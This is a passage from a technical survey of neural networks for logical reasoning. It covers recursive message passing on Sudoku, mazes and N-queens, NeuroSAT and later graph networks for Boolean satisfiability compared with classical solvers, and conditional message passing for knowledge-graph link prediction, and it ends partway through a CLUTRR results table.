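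After each supervision step, the program removes every candidate digit that the network gives a probability below 0.1. If each cell then has exactly one candidate, the puzzle counts as solved. If any cell has none, or the network signals a conflict, the program restarts from the original puzzle. Otherwise, it picks a random undecided cell, sets it to one of its remaining digits as a guess, and passes the smaller candidate sets to the next step.

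Within one attempt the candidate sets can only shrink, much as forward chaining can only add Out facts. Each step taken before the puzzle is finished fixes a cell that had at least two candidates, so it removes at least one. A puzzle with 17 givens starts with 64 × 9 = 576 candidates in its empty cells, of which 512 have to be removed, so every attempt must end. Unlike forward chaining, the method also makes guesses, which do not follow from the givens. The learned eliminations are not guaranteed to be correct either. The network cannot recover from wrongly removing a digit without a restart, so Davis and colleagues use a training loss that penalises false eliminations more heavily than missed ones.

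The best possible elimination step would keep a digit only if some solution uses it, so it would immediately solve any puzzle with a unique solution. In Davis and colleagues' tests, the trained transformer's first elimination step solved only 10.9% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, and the rest required guesses. With guessing and restarts, the 800,000-parameter model solved 99.99% of 422,786 test puzzles and gave only four wrong answers in 1.27 million attempts. When it fails, it almost always runs out of time instead of returning a wrong grid.

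### Results with about 30,000 parameters

Salvatori and colleagues compared much smaller networks on 1,000 test puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme and on Maze-Unique, a set of 30×30 mazes that each have a single shortest path. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers Maze-Unique to the earlier Maze-Hard benchmark because Maze-Hard has mazes with up to ten billion equally short paths, yet answers from HRM and TRM were counted as correct only if they matched one reference path.

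The four baselines are the lattice transformer, a variant in which cells attend only to their neighbours in the graph, the recurrent relational network, and Freinschlag and colleagues' symbol-equivariant model. The last is a recursive transformer built to treat all digits alike, so renaming the digits in a puzzle renames the digits in the model's answer in the same way.

| Network | Uses the graph | Lattice | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme (%) | Maze-Unique (%) |
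|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive message passing, one run | yes | no | 33k (mazes 61k) | 98.7 | 99.9 |
| The same, best of 64 noisy runs | yes | no | 33k (mazes 61k) | 99.9 | 100 |
| Recursive message passing with lattice | yes | yes | 24k (mazes 35k) | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| The same, with nodes for rows, columns and boxes | yes | yes | 33k | 97.6 | – |
| Lattice transformer | no | yes | 32k | 96.9 | 18.6 |
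| Lattice transformer restricted to the graph | yes | yes | 32k | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Symbol-equivariant model | no | no | 32k | 41.1 | 11.3 |
| Recurrent relational network | yes | no | 32k | 13.2 | 5.8 |

A difference of one percentage point is ten puzzles, so the order of the networks near the top means little. The gaps between those networks and the last two rows are far too large to be due to chance.

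The recurrent relational network's 13.2% is consistent with its earlier 96.6%, since the 2017 network had about 200,000 parameters, 180 times as many training puzzles, and easier test puzzles. The transformers also do much better at their usual sizes; the full lattice transformer, for example, reaches 99.99%. The table therefore compares these designs at very small sizes. At 16,000 parameters, no baseline solved more than 20% of the Sudoku puzzles, while message passing with the lattice solved about 99%. Training such a model took about ten minutes on one H100 processor.

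### Truncated gradients and the choice of graph

Sudoku has two natural graph representations. The *peer graph*, which Palm and colleagues used, links each cell directly to the 20 cells it constrains and has 810 edges. The *factor graph* adds 27 nodes for the rows, columns and boxes, and links each cell only to the three it belongs to, which takes 243 edges. A box node receives messages from all nine of its cells, so it can detect when a digit fits in only one of them. In the peer graph, a cell pools the messages from all 20 neighbours without distinguishing the ones that share its box. However, a message from cell to cell takes two rounds in the factor graph instead of one.

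With gradients through all rounds, both graphs reach about 99%. With truncation they differ, as these results for lattice models with 16,000 parameters show:

| Rounds with gradients | Peer graph (%) | Factor graph (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.5 | 85.3 |
| 10 | 98.3 | 95.7 |

Ten rounds in the factor graph allow five exchanges between cells, as many as five rounds in the peer graph. With exchanges matched, the gap is about two points (95.7% against 97.5%) instead of twelve, so the distance between cells explains most of it at this size. But distance does not explain everything, because with 12,000 parameters and the same five exchanges, the factor graph solved 82.9% and the peer graph 98.5%.

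Truncation does much less harm when the model uses the lattice. A peer-graph model trained with gradients through only 5 of its 60 rounds can then match one trained through all 60 for most sizes. In a model without the lattice and with 27 rounds per supervision step, the share of validation puzzles solved was 15.8% when 3 rounds carried gradients, 25.0% with 9, 41.4% with 18 and 87.2% with all 27. Salvatori and colleagues suggest that the lattice makes each step easier because the network only has to find the next safe eliminations. Without a lattice, the network must produce the full solution, which may depend on a chain of inferences longer than the stored rounds.

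The rounds without gradients still appear to help. With 24 gradient-carrying rounds each, a model with 96 rounds per step reached 89.6% and one with 48 reached 61.2%. Training instability makes this comparison less reliable, though. The 96-round model diverged at the original learning rate and needed half of it, and the 48-round model was also unstable at the original rate.

The correct path in the mazes is 100 to 140 cells long. On these mazes, cutting the number of rounds with gradients from 32 to 16 lowered accuracy at every model size, for example from 99.5% to 95.5% with 12,000 parameters. Removing a third of all rounds while keeping 32 with gradients made almost no difference.

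### Larger boards

The factor graph has an advantage when the problem size changes. In the N-queens puzzle, N queens must be placed on an N×N chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal, and the network has to complete a board that already has one to three queens. A square always lies on four lines, so the same factor-graph network fits a board of any size, whereas in a peer graph each square's number of neighbours grows with N.

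Most boards allow several completions. Training on a randomly chosen one pulled the network towards an average of the solutions, which is usually not a valid solution. Salvatori and colleagues instead trained it towards the valid solution closest to its current output.

Salvatori and colleagues trained networks of 16,000 parameters on 10×10 boards and tested them on larger ones. Their best configuration solved an average of 63% of 16×16 boards, compared with 26% for a recurrent relational network trained with 128 rounds and 2% for one trained with 64. Results varied widely between training runs, and one configuration averaged 57% with a standard deviation of 34 points. The paper gives two accounts of how many rounds the recurrent relational network ran in the test. According to one, it ran longer on larger boards until more rounds stopped helping. According to the other, it ran only as many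 rounds as in training, which would have put it at a disadvantage.

With many noisy runs and an external check to select a valid board, the recursive network reached close to 100% accuracy on boards up to 20×20. When the network's own halting score was used to select the board instead, accuracy was no better than with a single run. The network could therefore often find a solution on a larger board, but its halting score did not reliably identify that solution. In satisfiability tests, networks of the same kind also transferred to larger problems.

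Changing the size of a Sudoku is harder, because a larger grid uses new symbols. The message-passing network has a separate input for each of the nine digits, so it cannot accept a tenth. Freinschlag and colleagues avoid this by using the same starting vector for every symbol. Their full-sized model, trained only on 9×9 puzzles, also solves some 4×4, 16×16 and 25×25 puzzles. Earlier recursive transformers could not do this.

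### Which ingredient produced the gain

The recurrent relational network in the comparison used the graph but not the new training. Switching to the new training raised its accuracy from 13.2% to 98.7% on Sudoku and from 5.8% to 99.9% on mazes, even without the lattice. The maze result is partly due to a larger network, but the 35,000-parameter version with a lattice did equally well.

Within the new training, repeated supervision probably matters most. The model that sent gradients through all 27 rounds of each supervision step used no truncation and no lattice, and it still reached 87.2%. Studies of the transformers support this. In an ARC Prize Foundation analysis of HRM on visual puzzles, cited by Jolicoeur-Martineau, deep supervision raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while HRM's two-speed recursion added only about three points over an ordinary transformer. *Random Recursive Models* (2026)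 replaces TRM's fixed loops with layers applied in random order and matches TRM's 87.2% on Sudoku-Extreme. Without deep supervision, that model memorised the training puzzles and did poorly on new ones.

The effect of the graph depends on the task. Restricting the small lattice transformer's attention to the graph added about one point on Sudoku but raised the maze score from 18.6% to 99.4%. More parameters can apparently make up for a missing graph, since Davis and colleagues' transformer with 1.8 million parameters solved 99.8% of Maze-Hard without one when any shortest path counted as correct.

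When enough rounds carry gradients, the lattice changes final accuracy little, with 99.1% and 98.7% on Sudoku. It mainly reduces the compute needed for training. The lattice models trained for 20,000 steps, while the main Sudoku model without a lattice trained for 275,000. Part of that saving is lost when the model is used, because the lattice version searches with 64 parallel attempts and up to 1,000 supervision steps per puzzle.

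The small parameter counts also depend on knowledge supplied by the designers, who specified the edges of the Sudoku graph by hand. The network also automatically treats a grid and its mirror image alike. A plain transformer has to learn from examples which cells constrain each other.

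## Boolean satisfiability with NeuroSAT and later networks

Sudoku is one of many puzzles that translate into Boolean satisfiability (SAT). A SAT problem is a formula over variables that can each be true or false, and the task is to find values that make the formula true or to establish that none exist. The formula is a list of clauses. Each clause joins literals by "or", as in "not p or not q or r", where a literal is a variable or its negation. An assignment satisfies the formula if every clause contains at least one true literal. SAT is NP-complete. Engineers translate planning, scheduling and hardware verification problems into it, and their solvers handle practical formulas with millions of variables.

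### Unit propagation and where it stalls

If all literals of a clause but one are false, the remaining one must be true. Unit propagation applies this principle until nothing new follows. It is forward chaining in which "p is true" and "p is false" count as two separate facts, and a clause with three literals stands for three rules. The clause "not p or not q or r" becomes:

*p true and q true give r true.*

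*p true and r false give q false.*

*q true and r false give p false.*

These rules never test for the absence of a fact, so propagation is monotone and ends in a least fixpoint. The Sudoku elimination rules were also unit propagation, applied to clauses such as "this cell contains 1, 2, 3 or 4".

If no clause has more than one unnegated literal, running unit propagation to its fixpoint determines whether the formula is satisfiable. If propagation ends without a contradiction, every clause not yet satisfied has at least two unassigned literals. At least one of them is negated, so setting all unassigned variables to false satisfies the formula.

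With other clauses, the fixpoint may settle nothing. Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability*, give two formulas over three variables, here called x, y and z:

| Formula | Clauses | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | "x or not z", "not x or z" | x equals z |
| A and B | "x or y", "not x or not y" | x differs from y |
| A only | "y or z", "not y or not z" | y differs from z |
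| B only | "y or not z", "not y or z" | y equals z |

Every clause in both formulas has two unassigned literals, so propagation derives nothing from either one. But A has two solutions (x and z true with y false, or x and z false with y true), and B has none.

Guessing resolves both. In B, assuming that x is true makes z true and y false, which violates "y or not z". Assuming that x is false makes z false and y true, which violates "not y or z". Classical solvers likewise guess a value, propagate, and undo the guess if a contradiction appears. Modern ones also add a clause that records the cause of each contradiction. In the worst case, the number of guesses grows exponentially with the number of variables.

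### NeuroSAT

Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, asked whether a network could learn to solve such formulas with no built-in guessing or propagation. Their network, NeuroSAT, has a node for every literal and every clause. Edges link each clause to its literals and each literal to its negation. All literals start with the same vector, and all clauses share another. One iteration updates the clause states $c_j$ and then the literal states $h_\ell$:

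$$c_j \leftarrow \mathrm{LSTM}_C\Big(c_j,\ \sum_{\ell \in j} f(h_\ell)\Big), \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow \mathrm{LSTM}_L\Big(h_\ell,\ h_{\neg \ell},\ \sum_{j \ni \ell} g(c_j)\Big).$$

Here f and g are small trained networks, and $h_{\neg\ell}$ is the state of the opposite literal. After the last iteration, another small network turns each literal's state into a number, called its vote. The mean of all votes is the prediction. Training compares this prediction with a single bit for whether the formula is satisfiable, and never supplies a solution.

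NeuroSAT's training formulas came in pairs, one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable, that differed in a single literal and could not be distinguished by crude statistics. To make each pair, a program added random clauses until a solver reported that the formula had become unsatisfiable. Any assignment that satisfies the earlier clauses must then make every literal of the last clause false, so negating one literal in that clause makes the formula satisfiable again. Selsam and colleagues trained the network on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, using 26 iterations of message passing. An LSTM that received the clauses as a sequence did no better than chance, even on its own training set.

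NeuroSAT correctly classified 85% of new formulas with 40 variables and almost 200 clauses. It was correct on 96% of the unsatisfiable formulas and 73% of the satisfiable ones. In a typical successful run, nearly all votes stay slightly negative for several iterations. Then they all turn strongly positive within a few iterations and stop changing.

At that point the literal states form two clusters, which usually encode a solution. To read it out, Selsam and colleagues computed the two cluster centres, assigned each variable according to which centre each of its two literals was closer to, and tried both ways of labelling the clusters "true" and "false". This gave a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, nearly as many as the network classified correctly.

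NeuroSAT could also run for more iterations than in training. On satisfiable formulas with 200 variables, it solved under 10% in 26 iterations and 25% in four times as many iterations. Selsam and colleagues also translated colouring, clique and similar problems on ten-node graphs into 4,888 satisfiable formulas. NeuroSAT solved 85% of these within 512 iterations, although it had trained only on random formulas.

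### No certificate of unsatisfiability

Anyone can verify a satisfying assignment by checking each clause, but NeuroSAT produces no comparable certificate for unsatisfiable formulas. Its votes stay slightly negative for as long as it runs, as they also do on satisfiable formulas it fails to solve. A run that has found no assignment after 1,000 iterations therefore leaves open whether the formula is satisfiable, unlike forward chaining, which is finished once it reaches its fixpoint.

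Selsam and colleagues changed this behaviour in a narrow setting by training on data in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small contradictions, of three to nine clauses. The same architecture then reached 100% accuracy, and in 98% of cases the literals of the contradiction formed their own cluster. Selsam and colleagues believe that the network had only memorised the three contradictions. *Graph Neural Reasoning May Fail in Certifying Boolean Unsatisfiability* (2019) conjectures that message passing is too simple for proofs of unsatisfiability in general, but states that it does not prove this.

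### Formulas that colour refinement cannot separate

NeuroSAT cannot distinguish formulas A and B, however it is trained. In both, every literal occurs in exactly two clauses and every clause has exactly two literals, so colour refinement gives all literals one colour and all clauses another. The votes for A and B are therefore identical after any number of iterations. The network also cannot output a solution for A, because x and "not x" end in the same state.

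Peltonen and Wattenhofer prove that colour refinement can fail to distinguish formulas in hard problems as well. SAT remains NP-complete when every literal occurs in exactly three clauses and every clause has exactly three literals, but colour refinement cannot separate any two such formulas with the same number of variables.

Stronger versions of refinement colour groups of k nodes instead of single nodes, and some GNN architectures match them. No fixed k is enough to separate all satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. For every n, Peltonen and Wattenhofer construct a satisfiable and an unsatisfiable formula, with numbers of variables and clauses proportional to n, that refinement on groups of n nodes cannot separate. One formula states that every edge of a certain graph can be given a direction so that each node has an even number of outgoing edges. Each edge leaves exactly one node,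 so the outgoing edges add up to the total number of edges, and there is no solution if that total is odd. In their graphs, an even total guarantees a solution. The other formula counts a single edge at both of its ends, which flips the parity, so exactly one of the two formulas is satisfiable, but local patterns are not enough to tell which. Fixing some variables first does not help in general, even if their number grows in proportion to n.

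The NP-completeness of SAT does not imply that such pairs exist. SAT remains NP-complete when restricted to formulas with planar graphs, and refinement on groups of four nodes distinguishes each of these formulas from every other formula. A network may therefore be able to tell two formulas apart but lack the computation to determine which one has a solution.

To see how often the limit matters in practice, Peltonen and Wattenhofer took satisfiable formulas and added clauses that force literals of the same colour to have the same value. If the resulting formula is unsatisfiable, no ordinary message-passing network whose literals start alike can output a solution. Random formulas with three literals per clause almost always stayed satisfiable after three rounds of refinement. Of 448 formulas from the annual SAT solver competitions, many of them from industry, only 234 did. Passing this test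 shows that a network could represent a solution, but not that training would find such a network. Most of these networks are trained on random formulas, which the limit rarely affects.

### Comparison with classical solvers

The difficulty of a random formula depends on its density, the number of clauses per variable. With three literals per clause (3-SAT), large formulas are almost always satisfiable below a density of about 4.27 and almost never above it. With four literals (4-SAT), the threshold is about 9.93. The hardest formulas have densities close to these thresholds.

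In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) compared networks with classical methods across a range of densities. They retrained NeuroSAT with a loss that directly rewards satisfied clauses, because a supervised version did far worse. They also ran QuerySAT, a 2022 network that tests its current assignment against the clauses as it runs. Both networks ran for twice as many iterations as the formula had variables.

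The best classical method was focused Metropolis search. It picks a random variable from a random violated clause and flips it if this reduces the number of violated clauses. Otherwise, it flips the variable with a probability that is lower the more violated clauses the flip would add. Simulated annealing makes similar random changes but does not focus on violated clauses. Survey propagation passes probabilities between clauses and variables.

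| Method | 3-SAT solved (%) | 4-SAT solved (%) | 3-SAT density limit | 4-SAT density limit | 3-SAT time (s) | 4-SAT time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT, retrained | 84.5 | 47.5 | 3.8 | at most 8.1 | 14.6 | 24.9 |
| QuerySAT | 92.4 | 66.6 | 4.1 | 9.1 | 134.4 | 322.5 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 99.98 | 95.2 | 4.2 | 9.8 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8 | 82.6 | 4.1 | 9.5 | 1.8 | 13.0 |
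| Survey propagation | – | – | 4.2 | 9.7 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

The percentages cover formulas with 16 to 256 variables that at least one method could solve. The density limit is an estimate of the highest density at which a method still solves typical formulas as they become very large. The times are for formulas with 1,024 variables and exclude training time.

On 3-SAT, which most earlier studies used, the networks look almost competitive with classical methods. On 4-SAT they fall far behind, which Skenderi and colleagues relate to changes in how the solutions are distributed. At a density of about 9.38, the solutions of a 4-SAT formula split into many separate clusters, which makes search harder. But both networks fail at densities well below that, so clustering cannot fully explain their failure. The networks' results also deteriorated on formulas with more than the 256 variables used in training,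 while those of the classical methods remained stable.

None of the methods in the table can prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, but solvers that guess and propagate can. Selsam and colleagues conceded in 2018 that they saw no obvious way for a network like theirs to beat those solvers.

### Recursive message passing on formulas

Salvatori and colleagues applied their recursive network to the same benchmark and to *G4SATBench* (2023), a collection that groups formulas by size. The network has nodes for variables and clauses, and its edges record whether the variable is negated. Its loss uses no reference solution. If $p_\ell$ is the probability that the network gives to literal ℓ being true, the loss is

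$$-\sum_{c} \log\Big(1 - \prod_{\ell \in c} (1 - p_\ell)\Big),$$

so a clause costs little as soon as one of its literals is probably true.

In the version with a lattice, every variable is undecided, committed to a value or in conflict. After each supervision step, a program tests the current assignment against all clauses. If any are violated, the program picks a violated clause at random and commits one of that clause's undecided variables to the value that satisfies the clause. As with Sudoku, a contradiction restarts the run. The version without a lattice never tests its assignment against the clauses and relies on its learned halting score.

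The table shows the percentage of satisfiable formulas solved, by number of variables. "Paired" formulas come from the procedure that Selsam and colleagues used to generate their training data.

| Network | Paired, 10–40 | Paired, 40–200 | Paired, 200–400 | 3-SAT, 10–40 | 3-SAT, 40–200 | 3-SAT, 200–300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT, 430,000 parameters | 79.8 | 37.3 | 5.2 | 80.6 | 41.6 | 11.3 |
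| Recursive, 65,000 parameters, one run | 79.1 | 36.6 | 8.0 | 75.6 | 42.8 | 17.7 |
| The same, best of 64 runs | 89.6 | 55.8 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.2 | 44.8 |
| Recursive with lattice | 99.7 | 72.5 | 12.3 | 99.5 | 76.1 | 29.5 |

All networks tested on the largest formulas had trained on formulas of the middle size. In a single run, the recursive network does about as well as NeuroSAT with less than a sixth of the parameters. The larger gains come from repeated runs and from the lattice. Part of the lattice's advantage must come from the program around the network, since focused Metropolis search also tests clauses and repairs violated ones in much the same way, without any learning. The lattice's lead disappears on the largest formulas, perhaps because a longer series of random commitments is more likely to include a wrong one.

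The lattice version solved 95.6% of the 3-SAT formulas and 72.9% of the 4-SAT formulas in the benchmark of Skenderi and colleagues. These are the best results for any network so far, but simulated annealing solves more formulas of both types, and focused Metropolis search solves even more.

### Propagation, local search or belief propagation

There is little evidence that NeuroSAT learned unit propagation. Unit propagation fixes values one at a time and never changes them, whereas NeuroSAT has a complete assignment almost from the start and keeps revising it. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) also predicts that combining networks of this kind with unit propagation would improve them, which would be surprising if they already performed it.

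NeuroSAT's behavior resembles local search. *Concept Learning in the Wild* (Shoham, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examined the network's internal states as it ran on formulas with 500 to 2,000 variables. After one iteration, the states encode the majority assignment, which makes a variable true if it occurs more often without negation than with it. By iteration 30, they also encode each variable's *support*, the number of clauses that only this variable satisfies. Flipping a variable with no support leaves every satisfied clause satisfied. From then on, the network changes fewer than two variables per iteration on average, mostly ones with low support. In failed runs, the states encode support less accurately.

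Shoham and colleagues then built this preference into WalkSAT, a classical local search program, which made it about 1.5 times faster. They do not claim to know how the network moves much closer to a solution during the first 30 iterations, when it flips tens of variables at a time. They also trained a simplified network to imitate NeuroSAT's states and report that it performs equally well with 91% fewer parameters. Their detailed results contradict this, since the simplified network solved 23% of random formulas at a density of 4.2 and NeuroSAT solved 58%.

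Belief propagation is a classical message-passing method that estimates how often each variable is true across all solutions. Each variable sends a clause a message giving the likelihood of its two values, based on the variable's other clauses, and the clause sends back how likely it is to be satisfied under each value. *NSNet* (2022) is a network whose architecture can represent belief propagation as a special case, but the trained network behaves differently. Belief propagation solved the largest share of formulas, 34.3%, after 100 iterations and fell to 21.3% after 500, while *NSNet*'s share kept rising, to 43.0%. NeuroSAT also differs from survey propagation, a related method that on its own solved none of the 4,888 translated graph problems.

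Even perfect estimates of this kind would not always round to a solution. In formula A, each variable is true in exactly one of the two solutions, so all three estimates are ½. Rounding them up makes every variable true, which violates "not x or not y". *NSNet* therefore passes its rounded estimates to a local search program as a starting point. On larger formulas this raised the program's success rate from 24.8% to 51.0%, but plain belief propagation achieved 49.3%.

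The networks can be read more broadly as continuous optimisers, which covers both local search and belief propagation. *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (2024) finds that a trained network behaves much like belief propagation and like semidefinite programming, which replaces true and false with vectors and optimises them. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* likewise argues that such networks gradually increase the number of satisfied clauses by adjusting continuous values. Such an optimiser cannot prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, which is consistent with NeuroSAT's behaviour.

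The training task probably influences the network's behavior as much as the architecture does. Selsam and colleagues also trained the same architecture to predict, for each literal, whether any solution contains it. If none does, the opposite literal follows from the formula, so this task is much closer to logical deduction. The network became accurate within a few rounds and showed no sudden transition, but it produced both false positives and false negatives, whereas unit propagation never derives anything false.

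## Chains of relations in knowledge graphs

The networks for Sudoku and satisfiability store their conclusions in the states of single cells or variables. Kinship questions concern pairs of people. If Ann's mother is Beth, Beth's brother is Carl and Carl's daughter is Dora, then Dora is Ann's cousin, although no edge joins the two. The inference takes two rules:

*HasMother(x,y) and HasBrother(y,z) give HasUncle(x,z).*

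*HasUncle(x,y) and HasDaughter(y,z) give HasCousin(x,z).*

Predicting the missing edges of a knowledge graph, known as link prediction, often requires chains like this one.

### From node states to pair states

The simplest design computes one state per node and feeds the states of two nodes to a scoring function. This fails if the graph also contains a second, unconnected family of the same shape, say Alma, Bea, Cliff and Daisy. Colour refinement gives Dora and Daisy the same colour, so they end up in the same state, and every scoring function gives the same score to "Dora is Ann's cousin" and "Daisy is Ann's cousin". Giving each person an individually trained starting vector would separate them, but the network would not work for people absent from training.

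Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Expressivity of GNN in Rule Learning*, proved the general result that networks of this design, such as the relational graph convolutional network (R-GCN), can only combine a condition on one object with a separate condition on the other. They can express "x and y have the same colour" but not any rule that requires a path between x and y.

Marking Ann before the first round solves the problem. After one round Beth's state can record "mother", after two rounds Carl's can record "uncle", and after three Dora's can record "cousin". The mark never reaches Daisy. Each state now describes the pair of Ann and the node that holds it. Li and colleagues had marked nodes in the same way to encode reachability questions.

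### Neural Bellman-Ford Networks

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Bellman-Ford Networks*, built a link predictor, NBFNet, on this idea. To find the objects v that stand in relation q to a source u, it starts u with a trained vector for q and all other nodes with zeros. Each round then computes

$$h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{Agg}\Big(\big\{\mathrm{Msg}(h_x^{(t-1)},\, w_q(x,r,v)) : (x,r,v) \in E\big\} \cup \big\{h_v^{(0)}\big\}\Big),$$

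where $w_q(x,r,v)$ is a vector for an edge of type r from x to v, and depends on q. After the last round, a small network turns $h_v$ into the probability that q holds between u and v.

The name comes from the Bellman-Ford algorithm for shortest paths. With fixed operations in place of the learned ones, the update computes a sum over all paths from u to v:

$$h(u,v) = \bigoplus_{P:\,u \to v} w(e_1) \otimes w(e_2) \otimes \dots \otimes w(e_k).$$

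The operation ⊗ combines the edges along a path, and ⊕ combines the paths. When ⊗ is addition and ⊕ is the minimum, the result is the length of the shortest path. Using "and" for ⊗ and "or" for ⊕ gives the Reached rule.

Listing the paths soon becomes impractical. A route through ten forks, each with two branches of two edges that rejoin, has 1,024 paths but only 40 edges. Message passing avoids listing them because multiplication distributes over addition. If two branches contribute 0.2 and 0.3 and the next edge has weight 0.5, then 0.2 · 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.5 equals (0.2 + 0.3) · 0.5, so the node where they meet can add first and send a single message. The learned, nonlinear operations of NBFNet do not satisfy this law exactly, so the sum over paths explains the design but does not precisely describe what a trained network computes. Zhu and colleagues give no bound on the difference.

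One run evaluates every candidate answer to a question such as "who are Ann's cousins?" With a fixed number of rounds, a run takes on the order of $|E|d + |V|d^2$ operations for $|V|$ nodes, $|E|$ edges and states of length $d$. Each different source node or relation needs a new run, so predicting every relation between every pair of nodes takes $|V|$ runs per relation. On the test set of FB15k-237, NBFNet took 4 minutes. R-GCN, which computes the node states once, took 18 seconds, and a method that extracts a separate subgraph for each pair would have taken about a month.

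NBFNet achieved a mean reciprocal rank of 0.415 on this benchmark, compared with 0.273 for R-GCN, where 1 means that the right answer always comes first. NBFNet's score rose from 0.345 with two layers to 0.409 with four, then levelled off at 0.415 with six and 0.416 with eight. Zhu and colleagues suspect that longer paths contribute almost nothing to these predictions. They used six layers, each with its own edge vectors, so NBFNet is a fixed-depth GNN.

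### What conditional message passing can express

Huang, Ceylan and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Link Prediction via Relational Weisfeiler-Leman on Knowledge Graphs*, call the general scheme *conditional message passing*, because every state is conditional on a source and a query relation. The only requirement on the starting states is that the source differ from all other nodes. They compare such networks with a colour refinement of pairs:

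$$c^{t+1}(u,v) = \Big(c^{t}(u,v),\ \big\{\!\!\big\{(c^{t}(u,w),\, r) : r(w,v)\big\}\!\!\big\}\Big).$$

The double braces denote a collection that counts repeats. The first object, u, stays fixed while the second moves along the edges. No conditional network can distinguish two pairs that this procedure fails to distinguish, and some conditional network matches the procedure round by round. Ordinary relational GNNs are strictly weaker than conditional networks.

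Huang and colleagues also give an exact description in logic. Without an extra step that pools all nodes, the networks can express those first-order conditions on a pair (x,y) that one can build from the starting colours with "not", "and" and the step

*at least N objects z satisfy φ(x,z) and r(z,y),*

where φ is a condition already built. The cousin condition uses this step three times with N = 1. Because x stays available throughout, the network can also apply the triangle rule, which plain message passing cannot: a mark that starts at x is back at x after three rounds.

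The network does not identify any other object as one it has already reached. Suppose Ann has two friends, and each employs one man and one woman who are the parents of a child. A rule that requires *the same* friend of Ann to employ both parents holds for both children. If the two friends swap their male employees, the rule holds for neither child, but every state stays the same. Qiu and colleagues show that the network can express chains, and chains with a further object attached at the side, but not a fork that rejoins, as in this example. They propose giving a unique starting vector to every node with many outgoing edges. This has to be done sparingly, since rules that mention particular objects generalise badly.

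### Training on short chains and testing on longer ones

A link predictor can perform well without chaining rules. For example, NBFNet predicted that Oliver Hardy was American partly because an American had impersonated him. That is a sensible guess, but it does not follow logically. By contrast, Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019) built *CLUTRR*, a benchmark in which every answer follows from kinship rules.

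Their program generates a random family and picks a relation between two members as the answer. It then repeatedly replaces one relation with two that imply it, until the story has the desired number of facts. Crowd workers supplied the wording. In one story, Frank goes to the park with his father Brett and phones his brother Boyd, who takes his son Jim to a baseball game. The network must infer that Brett is Jim's grandfather. Networks are trained on chains of two and three facts, or two to four, and tested on chains of up to ten. Since training covers every way of combining two relations, a network that learned these rules and could apply them repeatedly would answer every test question correctly.

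An early graph attention network, which received the facts as a graph, was nearly perfect on new chains of three facts but became steadily less accurate on longer ones. Its accuracy also fell from 100% to 24% when it was trained on stories without extra facts and tested on stories with extra facts that linked people on the chain by a second route.

Results on text depend on both reading and reasoning. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) uses language models to extract the facts, then composes relations along a path with learned rules. Most of its errors come from extraction. The benchmark's answers also simplify real families, in which a brother may have a different father. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) excluded questions whose answers were ambiguous because of step-relations and in-laws, and composing the relations gave the benchmark's answer on 2,306 of the remaining 2,307.

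### Epistemic GNNs

Khalid and Schockaert (2024), in *Systematic Relational Reasoning with Epistemic Graph Neural Networks*, also mark a source, but they restrict each node's state to n non-negative numbers that sum to 1. These numbers represent how likely each of n primitive relations is to hold between the source and the node. The source starts at (1, 0, …, 0), which stands for identity, and all other nodes start at (1/n, …, 1/n), since nothing is known about them yet.

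A message composes the state f of the sender with the vector r of the edge:

$$\phi(f, r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_i\, r_j\, a_{ij}.$$

The vector $a_{ij}$ is a distribution over the possible results of following primitive relation i by primitive relation j. Training sets the vectors r and $a_{ij}$, and the primitive relations have no meaning fixed in advance. The receiving node takes the entrywise minimum or product of its old state and all incoming messages, which corresponds to intersecting sets of possibilities. It then rescales the result to sum to 1.

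The order of three events can serve as an example, with vectors chosen by hand. The primitive relations are "same time", "earlier" and "later", in that order. Event A, the source, is no later than B, and B is no later than C, so both edges have the vector (½, ½, 0). The path from A through B to C leaves four combinations:

| A relative to B | B relative to C | A relative to C | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
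| same time | same time | same time | ¼ |
| same time | earlier | earlier | ¼ |
| earlier | same time | earlier | ¼ |
| earlier | earlier | earlier | ¼ |

The composed message is (¼, ¾, 0). If we add a direct edge with the vector (½, 0, ½), meaning that A is no earlier than C, the entry-by-entry minimum is (¼, 0, 0). This rescales to (1, 0, 0), so A and C happen at the same time, which neither path establishes alone. Including C's old state, (½, 0, ½), in the minimum doesn't change the result. Adding the messages instead would give (¾, ¾, ½) and bring back possibilities that one path had excluded.

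Because every update uses the old state, an entry that reaches 0 stays there, much as a Sudoku candidate stays eliminated once it is ruled out. An Epistemic GNN approximates algebraic closure, a classical method that keeps a set of possible relations for every pair of objects and repeatedly narrows these sets. The network does this only for pairs that include the source. Khalid and Schockaert prove that, with suitable vectors, it reaches exactly the same conclusions as algebraic closure restricted to those pairs.

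The order of composition can matter too. In the chain "father, father, brother, daughter, brother, mother", a network that works from the left soon needs a relation for "grandfather's brother's daughter", which may never have occurred in training. A network that works from the right can first reduce the last five steps to "aunt", which leaves only "father, aunt". The Epistemic GNN therefore runs once forwards from the source and once backwards from the target, and combines the two sets of states at the nodes along a shortest path.

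The table compares accuracy (in %) on CLUTRR for networks given the graph and trained on chains of two to four facts. R5 and NCRL learn rules that replace two neighbouring relations with one. Conditional theorem provers search for proofs backwards from the question. The edge transformer keeps a state for every pair of objects and updates it using the states of pairs that link the two objects through a third.

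| Model | 5 facts | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic GNN, product | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 96 | 98 |
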